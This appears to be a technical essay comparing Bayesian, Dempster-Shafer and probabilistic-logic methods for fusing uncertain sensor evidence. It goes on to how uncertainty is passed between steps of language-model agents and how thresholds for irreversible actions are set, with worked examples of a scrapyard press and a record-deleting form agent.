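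The methods also give different results when the priors are unequal. If nine containers in ten are safe, Bayes' rule gives the disputed container a 0.95 probability of being safe, while the pignistic value stays at 0.68. Engineers can add the base rate to Dempster's rule as another source, which raises the result to 0.947.

Dempster-Shafer theory adds an interval from 0.64 to 0.71 and a conflict of 0.72. The narrow interval alone would suggest that the matter was nearly settled. The conflict figure distinguishes two confident sensors that disagree from a single vague sensor, either of which could produce a probability of 0.68. A Bayesian model can provide similar information if it includes each sensor's reliability as a variable. Once the sensors disagree, the probability of being reliable falls from 0.90 to 0.64 for the scanner and from 0.80 to 0.29 for the gas sensor, so a technician should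 check the gas sensor first.

### Head-to-head tests

Most direct comparisons come from military target identification, where reports often differ in their level of detail. One sensor may identify an aircraft's type while another identifies it only as hostile. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes a system that uses an extension of Dempster-Shafer theory for this reason. Its designers considered probability theory very capable but found belief functions a more natural way to handle information at several levels of detail.

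*A target identification comparison of Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer multisensor fusion* (Buede and Girardi, 1997) applies both methods to such a problem. Its aircraft scenarios covered several levels of identification and included missing reports and reports assigned to the wrong aircraft. Probability theory handled all of these, and its results converged much faster than those of Dempster-Shafer theory. This is good evidence that reports at different levels do not require belief functions. The difference in speed is harder to interpret because it depends on how much of the sensors' information the masses retain.

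The missile-defence study by Maurer and colleagues shows how large that effect can be. In their closing comparison, two simulated sensors observed a re-entry vehicle, a control module and a booster at 12 moments. Each time, each sensor measured two features of each object. A Bayesian network and Dempster's rule processed the same scenario in 1,000 runs. Maurer and colleagues derived the masses for Dempster's rule from the network's conditional probabilities, so both methods started with the same information about the sensors.

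When all the mass is on single objects, as in Zadeh's example, two sets overlap only if they are identical, so Dempster's rule becomes

$$m(o) = \frac{m_1(o)\,m_2(o)}{\sum_{o'} m_1(o')\,m_2(o')}.$$

With equal priors, each $m_i(o)$ is proportional to the likelihood of measurement $i$ for object $o$, so the result is the Bayesian posterior for two conditionally independent measurements.

Maurer and colleagues also tried two ways of assigning mass to sets of more than one object. The first gives the most probable object only the difference between its probability and the runner-up's. The second gives that object its full probability and divides the rest between the set of the top two objects and the set of all three. When the sensors barely distinguished the objects, belief in the re-entry vehicle settled below the Bayesian probability with the first method and above it with the second.

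A small calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose a measurement gives the three objects probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and four more independent measurements give the same values:

| How engineers build the masses | Leading object | Top two | All three | Belief in leading object after five measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the runner-up | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Full probability | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
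| Plausibility in proportion to likelihood | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Bayes' rule gives 0.92. The measurement favours the leading object over the runner-up by a factor of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. The ratio of their plausibilities is 1.25 with the lead-only masses and 2 with the full-probability masses. These ratios multiply with every report, so the error grows. Masses with plausibilities proportional to the likelihoods keep the ratio at 1.67 for each report.

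Maurer and colleagues found the full-probability masses more satisfactory because they converged faster, and concluded that the two methods agreed well. But the simulation drew its measurements from the same probabilities that the Bayesian network used, so the network's posterior was the right answer, and a belief above it is a fault when the action is irreversible. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario was designed to suit a Bayesian approach. The network also had more information, because its viewing-angle node linked the two features, while the published mass formulas take one feature at a time and average over the angle.

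Testing the methods with a wrong sensor model is a fairer test of their robustness. Peri (2001), in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, compared them on four simulated targets, each with two operating modes. The sensor measured a feature such as radio frequency, and the targets' ranges overlapped. Within its range, a target's readings followed either a flat or a bell-shaped distribution. Peri tuned each classifier to one shape and tested it on both.

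After five readings, the Bayesian classifier was right 70 percent of the time on average over the four combinations, and the Dempster-Shafer classifier 58 percent. The Bayesian results varied more, with a spread of 0.36 compared with 0.19. The Bayesian classifier was less accurate than the Dempster-Shafer classifier in one combination, where it was designed for readings with a bell-shaped distribution but the actual distribution was flat. This is probably because it gives a reading far from the centre a near-zero probability for the true target, and since the probabilities are multiplied, later readings are very unlikely to correct the mistake.

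Peri then changed the masses and repeated the test for classifiers that expected flat distributions. The methods now tied when that expectation was correct, and the Dempster-Shafer classifier did slightly better when the expectation was wrong. Changing the masses was enough to remove the Bayesian lead, so the original gap can't be a general property of the two theories. Peri's group then improved their algorithm by deriving plausibilities from likelihoods, similar to the method in the last row of the table.

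These results apply only partly to a scrapyard press. Maurer and colleagues measured the average probability given to the right answer, and Peri measured the share of right answers. Neither tested whether answers given a probability of 0.98 were correct 98 percent of the time. Both studies used simulated sensors with simple, known distributions. Recent comparisons that give both methods the output of the same learned perception model are hard to find. Peri's mismatched cases are probably the closest guide, because a learned model's likelihoods are always somewhat wrong in new conditions.

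### Criteria for a fair comparison

The International Society of Information Fusion set up a working group in 2011 to make such comparisons more systematic. *URREF*, by Costa, Jousselme and colleagues, describes the group's Uncertainty Representation and Reasoning Evaluation Framework and opens a special issue of the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion (2018). The basic idea is to keep a system's input data and type of output fixed and change only the method for handling uncertainty, so that evaluators can attribute a difference in results to that method rather than to, say, a better tracking algorithm.

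Costa, in *URREF Ontology*, defines an early version of the criteria, which cover a system's inputs, representation, reasoning and output. Four of them separate the three approaches well:

| Criterion | Bayesian methods | Dempster-Shafer theory | Probabilistic logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness: what the method can represent | Base rates and shared causes | Ignorance and sets of labels | Rules that link many facts |
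| Computational cost | Grows with the links between variables | Can double with each added label | Can grow exponentially with the number of facts |
| Interpretation: whether the output is clear enough to act on | A frequency, if the inputs are calibrated | Belief is not a guaranteed frequency | A frequency, if the facts and their dependence are right |
| Traceability: whether someone can explain the answer | Likelihood ratio of each report | Masses and conflict of each report | Facts used in each proof |

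Another criterion, consistency, guards against answers that are right by accident. Costa gives the example of an analyst who believes that apples from two baskets should be added by multiplying. With two apples in each basket, the analyst gets the correct answer, four, and may conclude that the method works. The shared answer of 0.68 for the scanner and the gas sensor could mislead a designer in the same way, since the methods give different answers when the reports agree or the priors are unequal.

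The framework does not produce a score or weight its criteria. Costa and colleagues describe it as a set of standards and guidelines, and accept that it reduces bias in such comparisons without removing it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) adds that the framework covers only some of the types of uncertainty that researchers study. The working group has since used it to analyse how ChatGPT handles uncertainty (Dunham, 2024, *ISIF Working Groups Report*).

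In one of the framework's case studies, a harbour officer has lost contact with a fishing vessel and must decide which of two unidentified tracks belongs to it. Costa and colleagues distinguish general knowledge, such as how fishing vessels usually behave, from evidence about the particular vessel, such as a camera operator's report. Bayes' rule relies on general knowledge, while Dempster's rule works on uncertain evidence about the particular case. A yard that has opened thousands of containers has general knowledge, and using Dempster's rule without a base rate would leave that knowledge unused.

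### A selection procedure

Strong advocates of probability consider the choice unnecessary. The statistician Dennis Lindley, for example, held that probability can do anything belief functions can do, and do it better. In *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer Reasoning for Knowledge-Based Fault Diagnosis*, which covers faults in equipment such as railway track circuits, Verbert, Babuška and De Schutter (2017) argue that the best framework depends on both the problem and the user's requirements. They match Bayesian probability to randomness and Dempster-Shafer theory to incomplete or conflicting information, but say other methods can also handle these types of uncertainty, though perhaps less efficiently or accurately.

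For an irreversible action, the following questions cover most of what a designer needs to know:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the yard know the likelihoods and base rates? | Use Bayes' rule | Use Bayes' rule with a range of values, or masses |
| Can every source tell all the labels apart? | Use single labels | Give those labels equal likelihoods, or put mass on the set |
| Can a source fail? | Add a failure state, or discount the source | Combine the reports as they are |
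| Does the yard know how the sources depend on each other? | Model the shared cause | Calculate under several assumptions |
| Do rules link many facts? | Pass the combined results to probabilistic logic | Use the combined result directly |
| Is there time for an exact calculation? | Calculate exactly | Calculate bounds |

Bayes' rule is the better default for the press, because a yard can measure the likelihoods and base rates by opening containers. It also gives a probability that the yard can compare with 0.98 and check against later outcomes. Masses are most useful during the first months with a new sensor or supplier, when any prior would be little more than a guess.

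Some sources cannot distinguish between certain labels. Peri describes a ship's receiver that detects a radar signal and lists the transmitters that could have sent it, each with a probability. A database then lists the aircraft that carry each transmitter. If one transmitter has a probability of 0.7 and three types of aircraft carry it, the natural mass function assigns 0.7 to the set of all three. A Bayesian who divides the 0.7 equally adds information that the receiver did not supply. But if the navy knows how common each type is in the area, it can give the three types equal likelihoods and let the prior divide the probability between them. Assigning mass to the set is therefore most useful when such information is missing.

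If the yard chooses masses, it also has to choose a rule for combining reports that conflict. El-Mahassni (2019), in *A protocol for selecting a rule of combination*, gives a procedure for choosing one for sensors that detect cyberattacks. If the true answer may be missing from the list of possible answers, he recommends Smets's rule. If the list is complete but at least one report is unreliable, he recommends Dubois and Prade's. If neither problem applies but parts of the reports contradict each other, he recommends Yager's. He reserves Dempster's rule for reports without any conflict.

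The order of the questions is sensible, because an incomplete list makes every later step unsafe. But the answer to the reliability question can discard too much evidence. El-Mahassni uses a version of Dubois and Prade's rule that assigns every product of masses to the union of the two sets. For the scanner and the gas sensor, this puts all the mass on "safe or unsafe", as if neither had reported anything. The yard would then hold the disputed container, but if it knows how often each sensor fails, it can keep more of the evidence by discounting their reports.

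Thierry Denœux's cautious rule, which El-Mahassni lists among the alternatives, is designed for sources that may overlap to an unknown degree. When two reports support the same statement, it keeps the stronger one instead of adding them up. A scanner report with a mass of 0.90 on "safe" therefore stays at 0.90 even if a component enters it twice. However, agreement between two sensors that really are independent doesn't strengthen the belief either. The rule also doesn't correct a faulty report, so if a dirty window has made 0.90 too high, the combined belief will be too high as well.

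**Limited time.** An interceptor missile has seconds to decide, and matching the objects tracked by one sensor with those tracked by another takes a lot of computation. Maurer and colleagues had three objects and therefore six possible matchings, but ten objects would have more than 3.6 million. To cope with this growth, they ran small networks in parallel and expected to need a separate program to discard unlikely matchings. A scrapyard can set a container aside, so lack of time is a poor reason to use a cruder method to decide what goes into the press.

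## Passing uncertainty between the steps of an AI agent

The scrapyard press gets its facts directly from its own detectors. An AI agent built on a language model usually has several more steps between a reading and an action, and each step may receive only what the previous one wrote down. A handoff is the passing of a result from one step or component to the next.

Suppose an office uses an agent to process scanned forms from customers who want their records deleted. On one form, the fourth digit of the customer number is smudged. The form reader, a perception model, assigns a probability of 0.62 to 40718, 0.34 to 40778 and 0.04 to all other numbers combined. The agent writes the number to its memory, looks it up in the customer database and deletes the record it finds. The office keeps no backup, so nobody can undo the deletion.

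### Where a tentative reading becomes a premise

An agent's uncertainty about what it read can disappear as soon as it generates text. If it reads a form with a smudged digit and writes "The customer number is 40718", the language model produces its later steps from that sentence, which doesn't show that a digit was unclear. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that an agent's own error, once it enters the history, constrains later steps as though the environment had supplied it.

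An agent's memory can also drop the uncertainty in a reading. Suppose the agent reads a customer number from a scan in which one digit is smudged. If the memory field has room for only one value, the agent stores 40718 with no sign that a digit was unclear. Another run may use that note a week later without access to the scan. By then the same number may also appear in the agent's summary and query log, and a verifier that compares the three will find that they agree. Treating that agreement as extra evidence would be double counting, since all three records come from the same reading of the smudged digit.

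The database query takes a single number and returns a record belonging to L. Okafor. This is weak evidence that the number is correct. If nine in ten possible numbers belong to some customer, a wrong number will usually return a record too, so the successful query raises the probability of 40718 only from 0.62 to about 0.64. The agent then sends the deletion tool a complete, valid call.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where a doubtful decision takes on a form that later components trust too much. In the paper's example, an agent chooses among three search queries. It gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another, but the search tool receives the same query both times. The uncertainty lost in the handoff, measured as entropy (which is zero when one option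 is certain), is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 in the second, almost the maximum for three options.

A later component can still detect a possible error, for instance because Okafor's name does not match the one on the form, but it cannot tell from "40718" that 40778 was a close second.

To test what a handoff should carry, Shi and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen-1.5B, answer questions using web search. They sampled 20 answers to each question and labelled the question uncertain if the answers varied enough in meaning. Features from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers behind its output, predicted this label better than a score, a written description of the doubt or the answer alone. However, the label records only whether the answers vary, so a form reader that misread the smudged digit the same way 20 times would count as certain.

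### How a score changes its meaning

Keeping a number at every handoff is not enough if the number comes to mean something else. Xia and colleagues describe an uncertainty statement as

$$u = \langle s,\ o,\ d,\ r,\ (a, c) \rangle,$$

where $s$ is the signal, such as a score, $o$ is what it is about and $d$ is the kind of decision it serves. The remaining parts are the place $r$ where the statement is available, the actor $a$ whose uncertainty it expresses and the actor $c$ who uses it. A handoff can change any of these. In the form example, the changes might look like this:

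| Point in the run | Signal | What it is about | What it is used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form reader | 0.62 | Whether the customer wrote 40718 | Choosing a reading |
| Note in memory | 0.95 | The average over ten fields | Accepting the form |
| Database reply | "Record found" | Whether 40718 exists | Continuing |
| Deletion call | 0.99 | Whether the call matches the note | Allowing the deletion |

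The 0.95 is the average of nine clear fields at 0.99 and the smudged one at 0.62. The agent's 0.99 may also be accurate, because the agent copied the number correctly. But the deletion tool uses that 0.99 to answer a question for which the evidence supports only about 0.64.

Better calibration would not fix this, since each score could be perfectly calibrated for what it measures. Xia and colleagues conclude that such failures are "often semantic before they are numeric". They also warn that a score can persist after losing its link to the item it describes, as happens to the 0.62 when the agent averages it with the other fields.

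A score that correctly ranks forms from clearest to least clear is enough to decide which ones a clerk should check first, but allowing a deletion requires a score for which a fixed threshold corresponds to the same reliability from one day to the next.

Xia and colleagues expect the most serious consequences where one component reformulates a signal for another, where the system turns the signal into an action, and where the system stores it. For tool calls, they describe systems that keep probabilities for several possible argument values and ask for clarification if the right one remains unclear. The form agent could similarly keep both 40718 and 40778 as possible values and look up each, which carries little risk because a lookup changes no records. Xia and colleagues also describe systems that combine the uncertainty of a tool's result with that of the answer built on it.

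### Why confidence at each step does not give confidence in the run

Even if every step reports a calibrated probability of success, multiplying these probabilities can give the wrong probability for the whole run. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step run in which both steps depend on the same coin flip. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, a confidence of one half is calibrated for each step and the product is one quarter, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the confidences and their product stay the same, but the run never succeeds.

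For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the correct figure depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of step $i$'s outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

If two steps are each correct with probability 0.95, the probability that both are correct is 0.90 when the correlation is zero, 0.93 when it is 0.5 and 0.95 when it is 1. Multiplying the two probabilities is therefore cautious when the correlation is positive, because the product is too low. But if the second step is there to catch errors in the first, assuming independence overestimates reliability, as with the three battery detectors that shared a lens.

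For longer runs, the exact rule multiplies conditional probabilities:

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that step $t$ succeeds given that all earlier steps did. If the form reader is right with probability 0.62, and each of the next three steps is right with probability 0.99 when everything before it is right, the run succeeds with probability 0.60. If the first number disappears at a handoff, the remaining three give 0.97.

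Lin and colleagues also derive how far $q_k$ can differ from $p_k$, the step's success rate over all runs:

$$q_k - p_k = \rho_k\,\sigma_k\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}.$$

Here $R_{k-1}$ is the probability that all earlier steps succeeded, $\rho_k$ is the correlation between that event and success at step $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is again the standard deviation of the step's outcome. For a step with a success rate of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.1, the difference is 0.007 if $R_{k-1}$ is 0.9 and 0.033 if it is 0.3. Errors in the simple product therefore grow over long runs. The bound that follows from this formula is of little use for such runs because, in a representative 20-step run, it allows an error greater than 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13.

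These formulas assume that one failed step ruins the run, so they don't cover an agent that misreads a number, notices that the names differ and corrects itself. The result also depends on what counts as success at a step. Looking up Okafor's record is a success if the step's goal is to find record 40718. Someone could instead count a step as successful only while the run can still end well, though nobody can observe this during the run. Under that definition, the first step would never succeed in the version of the coin example where the run never succeeds, so a confidence of one half would no longer be calibrated. The version where both steps succeed on heads would not change.

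Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in two settings. When models answered chains of questions, the interval for the correlation between step errors excluded zero in only one of four conditions, in which the reasoning chains shared a context. It barely did so, and the analysis did not correct for testing four conditions. The evidence was stronger in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where each action changes what the agent sees next. Success at a step was positively correlated with earlier success in both models tested. Beyond the first few steps, the simple product of the steps' success probabilities underestimated the chance that every step so far had succeeded.

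This evidence comes from one simulated environment, and the steps did not involve reading images. It suggests that when an agent is far too confident about whole runs, the most likely cause is that the step scores were already too high. Positive dependence between steps would have the opposite effect, making the product of their scores too low.

### Passing on one score

The simplest propagation methods reduce a run to a single figure. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainties $U_i$ of $N$ steps with weights $W_i$:

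$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_i U_i)^2}.$$

SAUP calculates each step's uncertainty from the probabilities that the language model gave to the words it generated, then applies a weight meant to reflect how far the agent has gone astray. To set the weight, it measures how far the run has drifted from the question and how poorly each action fits the observation that followed. A statistical model uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track. Training that model requires example runs in which someone has labelled these states.

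On three sets of questions, SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20 percent over earlier methods, meaning it better separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging over steps is a drawback when the agent is deciding whether to delete a record. Suppose the form reader's step has an uncertainty of 0.38 and three routine steps have 0.01 each. With equal weights, the formula gives 0.19. Ten more routine steps lower it to 0.10, although the risk of deleting the wrong record has not changed. A high weight on the reading step would prevent this, but an agent that misreads a digit stays on topic, so the distances used to set the weights may not reveal the error.

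Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits:

$$H(y_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{new}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t; y_i \mid y_{i+1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{inherited}},$$

where $y_t$ is the decision at step $t$, $x$ is the task, $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about another. The form agent's query shows why the split is useful. Once the agent has settled on a reading, the query follows automatically, so its new uncertainty is zero. It inherits the full 1.14 bits of uncertainty about the number, treating "any other number" as one option. A method that examined the query alone would find nothing wrong.

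Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would mean exploring every possible run. UProp instead samples several decisions at each step, continues with one, and repeats this for multiple complete runs. It estimates this uncertainty from how much the samples at earlier steps differed. In tests on computer-operation tasks and multi-step questions, its AUROC was 2.3 to 11 percent higher than that of methods that score each step separately.

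The samples must start before the agent stores 40718. Otherwise, every sample contains the same number and the inherited uncertainty appears to be zero. The method also assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same observations, which fails if colleagues are editing the database. Because it samples complete runs, an office would have to use a copy of the database or stop each run before the deletion.

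### Passing on confidence with reasons

Agentic uncertainty quantification (AUQ), the method of Zhang and colleagues, records uncertainty in words. For each step, the agent's memory stores its observation, its action, its stated confidence and its written explanation of that confidence. For the form, the explanation might be "the fourth digit could be a 7". Later steps then have access to the alternative reading.

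If the stated confidence falls below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1, the agent reconsiders before acting. It generates three new proposals that address the written concern and prefers an action that several of them support with high confidence. If the result is still doubtful, it loads its full history and tries again.

On ALFWorld, the ordinary agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks. Storing confidence and reasons raised this to 65.7 percent, reconsidering alone to 72.9 percent, and both together to 74.3 percent, so most of the extra successes came from reconsidering. Storing confidence and reasons had more effect on calibration, reducing the calibration error of each run's lowest confidence from 0.255 to 0.104. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the full method raised success from 29 to about 43 percent.

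Reconsidering can also make an agent more confident in a wrong plan. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence often rose more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. AUQ then writes the new confidence into memory, so a wrong decision reaches later steps with a high score. All three proposals about the smudged digit would depend on the same image, so agreement among them would add little evidence.

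In AUQ, a written doubt makes a cautious next step more likely, but no rule blocks an action such as a deletion. The method also depends on stated confidence, which Lin and colleagues found did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. A run that is still going after many steps is often failing, so stated confidence may appear to detect failure partly because it tracks the length of the run.

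### Passing on candidate answers

A method that retains the competing answers can change its mind without going back to the start. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, pass on a list

$$C_0 = \{(a_i, h_i, w_i)\}_{i=1}^{K},$$

in which each candidate answer $a_i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a compressed set of hidden-state features $h_i$. The weights sum to one. When new evidence arrives, the receiving step computes

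$$\tilde{w}_i = (1-\alpha)\,b_i + \alpha\,p_i, \qquad w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\tilde{w}_i\,e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j \tilde{w}_j\,e^{\rho_j}}.$$

The update mixes each candidate's inherited weight $b_i$ with its probability $p_i$ based on the new evidence alone. It then raises or lowers each candidate by an adjustment $\rho_i$ and rescales the results. A trained network sets the adjustments and, on some tasks, the mixing share $\alpha$. On yes-or-no questions, $\alpha$ is zero.

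Bayes' rule is a special case, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\rho_i$ equal to the logarithm of the evidence's likelihood under candidate $i$. Suppose the form agent looks up both numbers and finds that 40718 belongs to L. Okafor and 40778 to A. Brandt. The form reader reads the name on the form as A. Brandt, which it would do for 90 percent of Brandt's forms and for one in a thousand from anyone else. If customers write their own numbers correctly, the products are

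$$0.62 \times 0.001 = 0.00062, \qquad 0.34 \times 0.90 = 0.306, \qquad 0.04 \times 0.001 = 0.00004.$$

After rescaling, 40778 has a probability of 0.998. The agent had been about to delete the wrong customer's record.

Mixing gives a weaker answer. With equal priors, the name alone would give 40778 a probability of about 0.998, and averaging this with the inherited 0.34 gives 0.67. The adjustments can make up the difference, but LProp learns them from examples, so its weights aren't guaranteed to follow Bayes' rule.

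Shi and colleagues tested LProp with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They gave part of the evidence for each question to one step and released the rest to a later step in stages. The table shows answer scores, which on the first three tasks are the shares of correct answers and on HotpotQA measure word overlap with the reference answer:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, best other method | Qwen3-8B, LProp | Mistral-7B, best other method | Mistral-7B, LProp |
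|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.787 | 0.831 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.592 | 0.650 |
| MMLU mathematics (multiple choice) | 0.892 | 0.895 | 0.468 | 0.589 |
| HotpotQA (open answers) | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.290 | 0.402 |

LProp also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other four methods in all eight settings, with AUROC between 0.62 and 0.85. It used 61 percent fewer tokens than AUQ on average, and 71 percent fewer than UProp. In a further comparison with Qwen3-8B, passing on the hidden-state features corrected more errors than passing on probabilities alone or a short text summary.

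The comparison probably favors LProp somewhat. LProp was trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled questions for each task, while AUQ needs no training. SAUP ran with plain distances instead of its trained weights. SAUP and UProp cannot revise an answer, so the experimenters added a final step in which the model reconsidered once.

These tests used only text as evidence, not perceptual input, so it is unknown whether the same features would help with a smudged digit. The list of candidates is also fixed from the start. If the customer's real number is neither 40718 nor 40778, new evidence can move weight to "other", but LProp never selects that option as its answer. For a deletion, a large weight on "other" should stop the run. The features also require access to the model's internals, and a component built on a different model generally cannot read them.

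### What each method keeps

For a later step, the useful comparison between the agent methods and the fusion methods is what it can recover from the handoff:

| Method | Alternatives | Dependence | Origin of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | Lost | Hidden in the weights | Lost |
| UProp | Sampled, then reduced to a score | Between decisions | Lost |
| AUQ | Only if the explanation names them | Only if the explanation names it | Only if the explanation names it |
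| LProp | Kept, on a fixed list | Not modelled explicitly | Lost |
| Bayes' rule with tagged evidence | Kept | Kept if someone models it | Kept |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | Kept, including sets | Assumes independent sources | Lost unless someone adds tags |
| Probabilistic logic | Kept | Kept through shared facts | Kept in the proofs |

The agent methods are weakest at tracking where evidence came from. An agent that searches its notes for support can therefore count the same smudged digit as new evidence each time it appears, even with LProp's weights. Tagging evidence with its origin would prevent this, and tags are easier to manage in one agent's run than in a large sensor network. The fusion methods are limited because they need likelihoods or masses. A language model can describe a problem in words, such as a digit the customer has crossed out, even when nobody has measured either.

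### A handoff record for the form reader

The record below is an untested proposal derived from these sources. The question, permitted use, sender and receiver follow the account of Xia and colleagues. The weighted candidates resemble LProp's but omit the hidden-state features. The reason for doubt comes from AUQ, and the evidence list uses the tags from Bayesian fusion.

| Field | After reading the form | After comparing the names |
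|---|---|---|
| Question | Which number is on form 2291? | Which customer sent form 2291? |
| Candidates | 40718: 0.62; 40778: 0.34; other: 0.04 | 40778: 0.998; 40718: 0.002; other: below 0.001 |
| Basis of the probabilities | Form reader, calibrated on this office's forms | Bayes' rule, assuming customers write their own number correctly |
| Evidence counted | Scan 88102, number box | Scan 88102, number and name boxes; database records 40718 and 40778 |
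| Possible shared errors | All fields come from one scan | All fields come from one scan |
| Reason for doubt | Fourth digit smudged, 1 or 7 | Someone else may have filled in the form |
| What would help | Names on both database records | Confirmation from the customer |
| Permitted use | Looking up records | Proposing a deletion |
| Time of observation | Scan: 5 December, 09:12 | Scan: 5 December, 09:12; records: 09:14 |
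| Sender and receiver | Form reader to agent | Agent to deletion check |

The question changes between the columns because the name is evidence about who sent the form, and it tells us about the smudged digit only if the stated assumption holds. Recording the change stops a later step from treating 0.998 as a measure of how clear the handwriting is.

Ordinary software should copy the probabilities and evidence tags from one record to the next. If the language model rewrites them, it can replace 0.62 with "probably" and later omit the uncertainty altogether. The deletion tool should also reject a call that contains only a customer number. Requiring the record as well would make it part of the interface, as Shi and colleagues recommend for uncertainty in general. Long records add to the text that every later step must process, so the office could use them only for the fields that decide which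 record the agent deletes.

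## Deciding whether to act, look again, ask or hold

The office's deletion check now gives a probability of 0.998 that customer 40778 sent the form. Whether that is high enough depends on how much harm a wrong deletion would do and what the office would lose by waiting.

### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold for the press comes from comparing two average costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a container is safe, $L$ the loss from crushing an unsafe one and $c$ the cost of holding. Crushing a safe container costs nothing, so crushing costs $(1-p)L$ on average, and the yard should crush only if

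$$(1-p)L < c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

At the press, $c = 2$ and $L = 100$, so the threshold is 0.98. At a probability of 0.857, crushing has an expected loss of 14.3, about seven times the loss from holding.

The threshold rises quickly with the size of the loss:

| Loss from a wrong action | Required probability, if holding costs 2 | Error-free test cases needed to show it with 95 percent confidence |
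|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.98 | about 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | about 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 | about 15,000 |

If a wrong deletion costs the office 100 and asking the customer costs 2, a 0.998 probability that the deletion is correct is enough to go ahead. If the record holds years of medical notes and losing it would cost 5,000, the office needs 0.9996 and should ask. Few offices could test a form reader well enough to trust a figure that high. When the possible loss is very large, a designer will often gain more by making the action reversible than by improving the probability.

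### What another look is worth

Suppose the yard can scan a container again from another side for 0.5. The second scan catches 99 percent of unsafe containers and passes 95 percent of safe ones. For 1,000 containers, each with a probability of 0.857 of being safe, the expected results are:

| Second scan | Safe | Unsafe | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 814.5 | 1.4 | Crush | 143 |
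| Fails | 42.9 | 141.2 | Hold | 368 |

The scans cost 500, which brings the total to 1,011, or about 1.0 per container. Holding every container would cost 2 each, so scanning is worthwhile as long as each scan costs less than about 1.5.

Having this scan available changes the decision for other containers too. The same calculation for every value of $p$ gives three ranges:

| Probability that the container is safe | Cheapest choice |
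|---|---|
| Below 0.51 | Hold |
| 0.51 to 0.994 | Scan again |
| Above 0.994 | Crush |

The original threshold of 0.98 applies only when no worthwhile scan remains, so crushing a container at 0.985 immediately would be a mistake.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies the same choice for AI agents that rely on stored memories. In its example, an agent has a sixty-day-old shipping address with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent can reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is identical in both cases, so no score for the memory alone is enough to decide whether to check it.

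Suppose the address has a calibrated probability of 0.72 of being correct, not sending the parcel costs 2, and a check costs 0.2 and gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. The agent should send the parcel unchecked if a misdelivery would cost less than about 3, and check if it would cost between 3 and 85. Above 85, it should hold the parcel without checking, because even a confirmed address would be wrong 2 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that an imperfect check always has such an upper limit.

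The scan is worth paying for only because some results would lead the yard to hold the container. If the yard were going to crush the container whatever the scan showed, the average risk after the scan would still be 0.143, the same as before. It is therefore a mistake, though an easy one to make, to value a check by how much it will reduce the risk of the planned action.

Evaluating each check on its own can hide its value. Suppose a container is certainly depressurised, while "empty" and "free of batteries" each have an independent probability of 0.95. A perfect check of one statement raises the joint probability from 0.9025 to at most 0.95, so the yard would hold the container even if the check passed, and the check looks worthless. Checking both, at a cost of 0.5 each, and stopping if the first fails brings the average cost down to 1.17. Wang and colleagues found this effect in their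 system, AMV-Guard, which allowed 17 percent of the safe actions when it could plan only one check ahead and 100 percent when it could plan two, with no harmful actions in either case.

They tested the full system in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change phone settings. The experimenters had deliberately made many of the stored facts out of date:

| Policy | Cases with a harmful action | Average cost of checks | Cases in which the agent acted |
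|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

Checking everything still let many harmful actions through, probably because some facts had no available check and some checks gave wrong answers. AMV-Guard's zero counts only harm caused by errors in the facts behind an action. When the agent's planning mistakes are included, 7 percent of runs ended in harm. In a second environment, AppWorld, where only the core of the method carried over, AMV-Guard allowed harmful actions in 7.9 percent of cases. These results also come from simulations in which the system was told how reliable each check was, whereas a yard would have to measure that reliability.

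### When the second look repeats the first mistake

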